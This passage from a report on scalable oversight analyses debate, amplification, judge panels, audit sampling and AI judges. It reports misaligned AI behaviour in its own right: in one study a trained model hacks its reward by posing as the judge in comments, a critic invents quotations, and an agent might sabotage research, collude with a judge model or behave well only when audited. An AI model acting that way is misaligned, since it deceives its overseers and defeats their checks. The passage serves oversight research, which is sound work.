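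In more recent work, a model can split the question without human demonstrations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini broke questions into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. Lay people recruited online answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

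The questions split into 8.86 subtasks on average, of which 1.77 went to people. That q is low, but the results were poor. The 122 test questions were chosen because the model was unsure of them. With this method, the majority answer was right on 29.5% of them, compared with 35.2% for people working without help and 37.7% for the model alone.

The method did raise accuracy on questions that required looking up several separate facts, from 45% to 55%, though on only 20 questions. People received nearly half of the subtasks for those questions. In one set of transcripts where an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging its task, they received an average of only 0.3 of 13.3 subtasks, because the model was confident about the rest. All of the model's final answers on the transcripts of possible deception were wrong, so part of the saving in human time came from the model being confident when it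 shouldn't have been.

### Questions that do not split

Those transcripts also illustrate the main objection to amplification, that some questions do not break into pieces a person can judge in minutes. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With splitting, accuracy also fell from 50% to 8% on 12 graduate-level science questions that require weighing several technical constraints at once.

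Some evidence is spread so thinly through a text that it is lost when the text is split into parts. A novel may build a love story through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's "hand", meaning a dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. In Ought's experiment, a film review used the words "kids" and "brats" for characters who were immature adults. The details that showed their age were too scattered to fit into a short quote, so judges could easily accept the false claim that the characters were at high school.

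*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some of the pieces may themselves be hard questions, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming. Experts could disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. The paper leaves open how often this happens, and accepts that splitting a question is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

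Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a question doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one alone, the developers can train on the improvement and repeat. The person can also ask sub-questions in sequence, so that each depends on the previous answer. Organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting aims, which copies of a model would not have. Because the tree of sub-questions is used only to produce training data, the finished model may learn to consider a question as a whole.

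This is a good reply when splitting only wastes effort, but not when it removes the information needed to answer the question. The combined answer can then be worse than the model's own, and training on it would make the model worse. On the science questions, the combined answers were less accurate than the model's own, which were right 33% of the time.

Better ways of splitting tasks might fix some of these failures. Xu and colleagues tested only one splitting method on one model. They suggest telling the model to include the actual question, such as whether the assistant is behaving suspiciously, among the subtasks. Wu and colleagues suggest letting workers consult the original text when a summary is confusing. But for the science questions, Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting experts, which would defeat the purpose of using lay judges.

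### One path or every branch

In debate, an opponent chooses which branch of a large tree to follow. In the tree with five sub-questions per question and six levels, the opponent makes six choices, and the judge considers only one of the 15,625 questions at the bottom. Under amplification, a person who splits the top question makes six judgments, and models handle everything below.

Debate needs few human judgments only when the opponent can find the flaw. When it can't, the number of runs can grow as ρ^d. In amplification, separate copies of the model answer the sub-questions with no opponent and no side to defend, so the method doesn't require finding a single false step among thousands, but no one checks for one. In the book project, workers judged each summary only against the text they were given, so a mistake in a lower-level summary could pass into the final one unnoticed. Whole-book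 summaries scored lower than those from any separate step.

Recursive critique also follows a narrow path. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 people write critiques comparing two answers to a question, then compare two of those critiques, then compare two critiques of the critiques. If people do all the work, the three levels take about three, five and seven times the effort of a single answer, because each level adds two pieces of work instead of multiplying the total. On high-school maths, accuracy rose from 66% for single answers to 94% at the third level. A majority vote among seven separate answers, which takes about as much effort as the third level, reached 86%.

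If AI systems write everything except the last critique, a person makes one judgment per question, as in a debate. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, that judgment took 15 to 25 minutes. On harder maths, with the larger of two AI models, people were right 44% of the time when answering alone and 69% when comparing two AI answers. Adding one level of AI critiques raised this to 70%, and adding a second lowered it to 66%. The second level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of task and model.

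## How long one verdict takes and how many judges it needs

Each question that goes to human judges takes k × t of their time, where k is the number of judges and t is the time each one spends. For a short debate between AI systems, t is about 11 minutes. k is harder to determine because it depends on how often a single judge is right and how often judges make the same mistakes.

### Minutes per judgment

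The 11 minutes come from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Lay people in their experiment judged claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued opposite sides. The judge recorded an initial answer, read three rounds of argument, wrote a question or comment after each round, and gave a final answer with a reason. The 448 debate sessions that passed quality checks took about 11 minutes each, or 82 hours in all. The 51 judges averaged 8.8 sessions, or a little over an hour and a half of judging, which is too short to show the fatigue of a full working day.

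The judges also took part in consultancy sessions, which researchers use as a baseline for debate. In these, a single AI adviser argued for the right answer half the time. The sessions also took about 11 minutes, so hearing from a second AI system in a debate took the judges no extra time.

Much of the 11 minutes may have been spent writing. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate was at most 600 words. Reading that many words takes two and a half minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Carro and colleagues report hourly pay, which ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 across the experiments, but not how many minutes people took.

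Irving and Askell capped the transcripts of their informal debates between experts at 3,000 words and asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on each. Reading alone would take about 12 minutes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment that allowed 15 minutes in total for instructions, a practice round, a single debate and two questionnaires. Both figures are planned times rather than measured ones.

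Experience may shorten the time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) deals with court cases in which the defendant has not responded. Court staff typically spend about four minutes checking whether such a case meets the legal requirements. Participants without that experience had up to ten minutes, a limit the researchers based on pilot averages. Checking a file against a list of requirements differs from weighing two arguments, but if practice helped debate judges as much, t would fall by more than half. The experiment also shows a danger of time limits, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when the ten minutes ran out.

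### The people who never became judges

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find their judges. They shortlisted 158 and accepted 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. From these they picked 51 to judge the debates, or about one in thirteen of those surveyed. They favoured people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well in the consultancy sessions.

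The survey, which paid about $16 an hour, took a median of nine and a half minutes, or roughly 103 hours for 650 people. The debate and consultancy sessions together took 164 hours, so the overhead o in the formula for judging hours was about 0.6, counting only the survey. Most schemes would need less screening, since this survey had to find equal numbers of people with opposite beliefs. But the 0.6 leaves out time spent on sessions the researchers later rejected.

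Other experiments excluded fewer people. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 and kept 507. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the groups. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* excluded 31 of 400 participants, who either failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. Anyone planning a jury chosen by lot would also have to pay people who fail such checks, and decide whether to count their votes.

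### How often one judge is right

In the debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, judges were right 63.2% of the time beforehand and 70.1% afterward. Accuracy rose by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Since the researchers selected these judges for thoughtfulness, people drawn at random might do worse.

Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them before concluding that they were not viable. Participants first stated a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all, and then answered the specific question. Each participant then read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again.

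Among the 92 people in the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4% from right to wrong. In another version, participants answered a related question afterwards instead of the one debated. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

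A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is not much better than a coin toss, and with only 92 participants, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The result also combines two groups. Debate raised accuracy from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who began with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who began with the false one. The second group improved more but was still wrong over half the time.

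Earlier experiments found much higher accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, report that judges were right 84% of the time in debates between people and 74% of the time in consultancies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, report that human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In both experiments the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they must give up a belief they already hold. If so, the higher figures apply to questions on which judges have no opinion yet.

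Results differed for AI judges. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models, which were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate clearly improved only one of them, GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, so that about half would start out wrong, as people did. With these instructions, the commercial models were right 51% to 61% of the time after debate, much like the human judges.

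Rahman and colleagues got better results from their AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about the same as people. Its accuracy reached 78.5% when it played characters with the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, and the debaters knew about these.

### Voting and discussion

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes afterwards. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and in 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people.

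Most of that rise came from the debate, not the voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after reading the debate, so taking the majority of three added about four points.

Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, small groups read the debate and then discussed it in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. A ten-minute discussion among three people takes 30 minutes of their combined time, almost enough for three more people to judge the debate on their own.

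### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed why a majority vote can be more reliable than a single judge. Suppose three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all three are right is 0.576³, or 19.1%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.576² × 0.424, or 42.2%. The majority is therefore right 61.3% of the time. That rises to 70% with eleven judges and about 86% with 51, and it approaches 100% as the panel keeps growing.

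It takes about 115 of these judges to reach 95%. At 11 minutes each, one verdict then takes about 21 hours of human time.

The number falls quickly as judges improve. If each judge is right with probability p, the number needed for 95% is roughly:

k ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

The right answer's average lead grows in proportion to the number of judges, but the random scatter in that lead grows only with the square root of the number of judges. For the panel to be right 95% of the time, the average lead has to be about 1.645 times the scatter, so the number of judges needed is proportional to the square of 1.645, or about 2.7. The panel size depends mostly on the distance between one half and p, the chance that a single judge is right, and doubling that distance cuts the panel to about a quarter.

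| How often each judge is right | Judges needed for about 95% | Human time at 11 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) | 115 | 21 hours |
| 65% | 27 | 5 hours |
| 70.1% (Rahman and colleagues) | 15 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 84% (Michael and colleagues) | 5 | 55 minutes |
| 88% (Khan and colleagues) | 3 | 33 minutes |

The table uses 11 minutes for every row, although the debates differed in length, and it treats each accuracy figure as exact. Given the margin of error in the first row, the true accuracy could be 67%, and about 21 judges would be enough. It could also be 50%, and then no number of judges would be enough.

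Improving the judges therefore saves far more time than it is likely to take. If a scheme raised accuracy from 57.6% to 65%, each verdict would need 88 fewer judges. Even if every remaining judge took twice as long, the total time would fall from 21 hours to 10.

Counting only the judges who feel sure can also raise accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that judgments from people at least 85% confident were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments in the same pool. If mistakes are independent, reaching 95% accuracy takes nine of the confident judges or about 51 from the whole pool. But only 27.6% of judgments were that confident, so a planner would have to ask about 33 people to get nine, which is about a third fewer than 51. This filter may not work for AI judges, because those instructed to hold a false belief were less confident when they were right than when they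 were wrong.

The 95% target makes most sense for review in deployment, where each verdict matters on its own. In training, developers could instead spread the same 115 judgments across 115 debates. Many of the verdicts would be wrong, but the system would learn from all of them together, so the random mistakes would partly cancel out.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Condorcet's calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently of one another. Judges who read the same transcript don't meet that condition, because they all depend on what is in it. In an early debate that Irving and Askell describe, the layperson taking part misunderstood the question of whether two classes of computing problems are probably equal. The honest debater didn't notice or correct the mistake, and the layperson sided with the liar. Any later reader with the same misunderstanding would have found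 nothing in the transcript to correct it.

Khan and colleagues traced most of the wrong verdicts in their debates to the debater with the right answer, who had usually chosen poor quotes. Additional judges would have seen the same quotes. People also share habits of mind. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants who checked an AI system's answers through online research became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

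Statisticians measure this overlap by a correlation, r. It is 0 if judges' mistakes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The uncertainty in an average of k independent votes, measured as variance, is v/k, where v is the variance of a single vote. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is larger, v × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. This is what n independent judges would give if:

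n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

So k judges with shared mistakes are worth about n independent ones. As k grows, n approaches 1/r but never reaches it.

| Judges on the panel | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 27 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 115 | 17.2 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

With a correlation (r) of 0.1 between judges, the panel of 115 is worth about nine independent judges. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time instead of 95%, and adding more judges barely helps. No panel, however large, can be worth 115 independent judges unless r is below 1/115 (about 0.009).

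The measured correlation between AI judges on a panel is high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families helped only somewhat. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

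This fits the finding by Carro and colleagues that enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion made panels of identical models slightly worse, because models in the minority tended to adopt the majority's verdict whether or not it was right. When the researchers required agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in seven-judge panels that mixed different models and characters, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

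None of the debate experiments reports r for human judges. It is probably lower than for AI models, since people differ more in what they know and believe. Condorcet's formula predicts that three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will reach a correct majority 63% of the time, and the groups of three that Carro and colleagues formed did so 62.5% of the time. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about eleven points, so the result doesn't rule out substantial correlation between judges.

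A planner who doesn't know r has little reason to use very large panels. If r is 0.1, the first nine judges take 99 minutes in total and are worth five independent judges. The next 18 take 198 minutes and add the equivalent of only two and a half more. If r is higher, the extra judges add even less.

Lowering r may help more than adding judges. Drawing judges by lot brings in people with different backgrounds, although a small panel can still lean one way by chance. Judges can also vote before they talk to each other, since discussion lets one person's mistake spread. Each judge could also get a separately generated debate on the same question, so that a badly chosen quote would mislead one judge instead of the whole panel. The extra debates would take more of the AI systems' time but no more of the judges' time.

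### When most judges are wrong

As Irving and Askell pointed out, Condorcet's theorem also implies that if judges are right less than half the time, a majority vote is right less often than a single judge, and larger panels do even worse. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who began with a false general belief were right 44.4% of the time after the basic debate. If such judges voted independently, a majority of three would be right 41.6% of the time, and a majority of 115 only about 12% of the time.

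The real groups of three followed the same pattern. After the debate, the majority was right in 83.3% of the groups where most members had been right at the start, and in 41.7% of the groups where most had been wrong. Weighting votes by confidence raised the 41.7% only to 44.4%.

A judge's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right on 70 out of 100 questions, but only a 30% chance on the other 30. On average, one judge then gets 58 right, slightly better than in the experiment. A panel of 21 gets about 68 of the first 70 right, compared with 49 for a single judge, but only about one of the other 30, compared with nine. The panel's total is 69, and no panel, however large, can be expected to get more than 70. The mistakes are correlated because each judge is likely to get the same 30 questions wrong. In this example r is about 0.14, so even a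 huge panel is worth only about seven independent judges.

On the 30 misleading questions, about 70% of a large panel agrees on the wrong answer. The majority is the same size on the questions the panel gets right, so nobody could use the vote to tell the two kinds of question apart.

Training could make such questions more common, because it rewards debaters for winning, and arguments that mislead most people win even with a large panel of judges. Researchers call exploiting judges' weaknesses this way "judge hacking". Carro and colleagues used debaters that had not been trained against human judges, and assigned them statements to argue for. Their study therefore tested ordinary persuasive arguments, not the most misleading ones an AI system could find.

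Adding judges helps on these questions only after something else has raised individual accuracy above 50%. Among people who started with a false belief, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, most of the way to 50%.

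## Reducing the load by sampling cases and training AI judges

If an AI system makes a million decisions a year and one lay judge spends 11 minutes on each, the judging takes about 183,000 hours. People can spend far less time if they judge only a share of the decisions (f in the formula for judging hours). They can check a random sample, or train an AI judge on their verdicts and let it decide most cases.

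### Random audits

In a random audit, people judge decisions drawn by lot and use the results to estimate how often the system fails overall. If it fails in a share p of its decisions, the chance that n random cases are all fine is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would come out clean only about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 3,000 is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower. In general, if n cases show no failure, then with 95% confidence:

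failure rate < 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug regulators rely on the same rule, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a side effect appears in none of the 1,500 patients in a trial, it could still affect up to 1 patient in 500.

The number of decisions the system makes hardly matters. A sample of 3,000 is 0.3% of a million decisions and 0.0003% of a billion, but it supports the same bound and takes the same 550 hours. What raises the cost is wanting a lower bound:

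| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Hours with one judge at 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 550 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 in a million | 3,000,000 | 550,000 |

The work in the last row would take about 300 people a year, full time. If judges find one failure in 3,000 cases rather than none, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

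The bound covers only the version of the system that people audited, and only the kind of work it was doing at the time. A major update requires a new sample. A separate bound for medical questions would need 3,000 clean medical questions, no matter how many other questions people had checked. The system must also be unable to tell which decisions people will audit, or it could behave well only on those.

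### When the auditors make mistakes

The 3/n rule assumes that judges catch every failure and never flag a good decision. Sensitivity is the share of failures they flag, and specificity is the share of good decisions they pass.

The bound weakens in proportion as judges catch fewer failures. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers decided whether medical cases involved an adverse event, meaning harm caused by the care itself. Their sensitivity, the share of adverse events they caught, averaged 65% and ranged from 6% to 93% across reviewers. If lay judges caught 65% of an AI system's failures, finding none in 3,000 cases would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 650. Restoring the bound of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,600 cases, or 850 hours.

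False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose judges catch every failure but wrongly flag 5% of good decisions. In a sample of 3,000 decisions, they would flag about 150 if the system never failed, and about 153 if it failed once in 1,000 decisions. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 12 either way, so the count couldn't reliably show whether the system was failing. A sample of 142,000 would take 26,000 hours and still give only a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

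There is a standard correction for such errors, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If judges catch every failure but also flag 5% of acceptable cases (a specificity of 95%), and they flag 5.095% of cases overall, the true failure rate is 0.1%. If they actually flag 5.1% of acceptable cases, the same 5.095% implies that the system made no mistakes. Correcting for judges' errors when failures are rare therefore requires knowing their false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

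Public health surveys have the same difficulty. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how many positive tests a survey of 500 can contain and still show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% are infected with a tapeworm. The count must stay below 15 for one test, and below 8 for another with the same sensitivity but higher specificity. Surveyors who underestimate the specificity set the limit too high and may declare an infected region free of disease.

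A false-alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic for lay judges. In the debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, reaching 95% accuracy would take 15 judges per case, assuming their mistakes were independent. Having 15 judges review each of 3,000 cases would take 8,250 hours and still leave a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

A less time-consuming remedy is to recheck the flagged cases. In a review of methods for showing that an infection is absent, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) note that veterinary authorities trying to establish that a country is free of a cattle disease usually treat specificity as perfect, because investigators follow up every positive test until they have confirmed it or shown that it was false. An AI audit could do the same. Spending three more hours on each of the 153 flagged cases would add about 460 hours to the original 550.

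The second check has to be better than the first, for example by giving reviewers more time, better tools or expert help. More people with the same misunderstanding would only confirm the false alarm. Agreement is also weaker evidence when failures are rare. In the study of medical reviewers, where nearly half the cases were adverse events, a case that 14 of the 30 reviewers flagged had a more than 99% chance of being one. If only one case in 1,000 were an adverse event, the chance would be about 15% with the same 14 flags. A second check of flagged cases also can't catch failures that the first judges passed.

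### Sampling by risk

Meletis and colleagues also recommend testing the animals most likely to be infected, because the same number of tests is then more likely to find the disease. Similarly, people overseeing an AI system could mostly review decisions that an automated monitor flags as suspicious, as in the scheme of Shah and colleagues.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, of which 1,000 are failures, and the monitor marks 10,000 decisions as risky. If those 10,000 include 800 of the failures, a random sample of 36 risky decisions has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Reviewing that sample takes under seven hours, compared with 550 hours for a random sample of all decisions with the same chance of containing a failure.

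The saving depends on the monitor looking for the right signs. If it doesn't, 36 clean cases are almost no evidence about the other 990,000 decisions. An AI system that had learned what the monitor looks for could also keep its failures out of the risky group. So people still need to check a sample of the decisions that look safe.

To estimate the overall failure rate from such a mixed sample, they have to weight each case by the number of decisions it represents. If they check 1,000 cases from each group, a risky case represents 10 decisions and a safe-looking one represents 990. A single failure among the safe-looking cases then adds 990 to the estimated number of failures. Because one judgment can change the estimate so much, sampling by risk is much better for finding failures than for proving that few remain.

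### Small harms and single catastrophes

A failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows almost 1,000 failures in a million decisions. That may be acceptable if each failure wrongly denies someone a small refund, since the company can repay those customers and the developers can fix the cause. Audits work well here because the harm repeats, so a small sample is likely to include some of it, and because nobody has to catch each case in time.

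Neither is true when a single decision could be catastrophic. An audit of 3,000 decisions in a million has a 0.3% chance of including any particular one, and judges would usually reach it after the damage was done. Even the 550,000-hour audit could not rule out nearly ten catastrophes in ten million decisions. And if a catastrophic action requires circumstances that have not yet arisen, no sample of past decisions could contain it.

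Meletis and colleagues describe choosing how much to check by minimising the cost of surveillance plus the expected cost of what it misses. For small harms, the total is lowest with a modest sample. For catastrophes, the expected cost of misses dominates, and the policy with the lowest total cost may be to review every action of the dangerous kind before it happens, in which case f is 1 and sampling saves nothing.

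### What people supply to an AI judge

An AI judge trained on people's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed, can rule on every decision while people review only a few. It has to generalize to topics, arguments and debaters that did not appear in the debates people judged.

People also have to supply more verdicts to measure how often the AI judge is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a system is right half the time, this judge will score it at 60%. The correction for audits also works here and recovers the true 50%.

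In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough to estimate a system's accuracy to within a range less than ten percentage points wide. At 11 minutes each, that is 37 hours, however many answers the AI judge marks. But the range narrows only with the square root of the number of labels, so a range a hundred times narrower, which measuring rare failures would require, takes ten thousand times as many labels, or about two million. Lee and colleagues also treat the human labels as the truth, so their correction measures how far the AI judge departs from people, not whether the people were right.

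Developers would need fewer labels if they could reuse them for each new model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid on new material if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by having two AI judges mark Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions. Fiedler scored the judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

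| AI judge and subject | Score on Gemma 3's answers | Score on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, maths | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, both judges were far worse at marking one model's answers than the other's. Using labels from one model's answers to correct both models' scores could produce a confident result that ranked the weaker model first. In simulations where the judge's quality differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one. People therefore need to label some answers from each new model, at least until they have shown that the judge marks both models' answers equally well.

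### The debate safety case

Continuous training keeps creating new versions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues work out what developers would have to show to rely on AI judges in that situation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

The setting is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They have used debate to train the agent to answer honestly, and they continue to use debates to evaluate its every answer and action during use. They regularly retrain the agent on the results. Before anyone uses a paper, it must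 also pass a set number of separate debates.

People could not judge all of this, so a model that simulates human judges decides the debates. Buhl and colleagues require that the human judgments it imitates contain no systematic errors and that the imitation add none of its own. Random errors should average out over training. Trial debates could provide evidence about the human judgments, particularly in subjects like maths where the right answer is known, but people might do worse on questions that nobody can check. The main worry about the imitation is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

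They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They make this easier by excluding questions that involve value judgments, and that exclusion removes much of the reason for choosing judges by lot.

The case also requires low stakes. The most harm a single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, must be small compared with everything at risk. Suppose the agent makes an error in one action out of 1,000 and takes 1,000 actions between retrainings. If errors are independent, the chance of enough errors for sabotage in that period is about one in nine million when sabotage takes ten bad actions, and 63% when it takes one. But errors might not be independent, because an agent that had found a weakness in the judge could exploit it repeatedly.

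UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts in its post on the safety case that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. It hopes that such a system could generate many candidate actions and have them checked before carrying any out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases more generally for justifying a system after developers have built it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

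### Training against an AI judge

The safety case relies on debate keeping an AI judge accurate while another model is trained to get high scores from it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking is learning to score highly without doing the task well, and RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the score.

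The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed unchanged during training. In the ordinary version, a model called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy called Bob first criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

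| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the AI judge alone and using the known answers, or only about two percentage points. More importantly, without debate, Alice's rewards then kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable when nobody knows the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

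Debate also gave Bob a chance to cheat. With no length limit, he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept him from explaining subtle mistakes. When the judge was deliberately weakened, he invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable but made no difference with the normal judge.

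Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster when it compared two solutions side by side, as human raters often do. The experiment involved no human judges, and every problem had a definite answer. An AI judge trained on lay verdicts about values or open-ended research might be easier to fool, and researchers would find it harder to notice when that happened.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

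Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. They paired stronger models with weaker AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. The comparison condition had no critic. Neither the stronger model nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, and the judge could see the whole problem.

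Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In one of these pairings, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference.

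In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither was true of the other two pairings. Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written instead.

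This explanation is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairings. It does suggest that people could usefully read a sample of an AI judge's reasoning before anyone relies on the judge, to see whether it tests the critic's objections or just repeats them. Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of rebuttal changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. If the same is true of human judges, an audit could take less of their time by showing them only one answer and one criticism.

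### Panels of AI judges

Adding more AI judges costs little, but it does little to make up for their errors because they make so many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. On one set of questions, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

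Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar mistakes, the two models came from different companies. Statistical methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, except for one unstable method that did better on some questions and worse on others.

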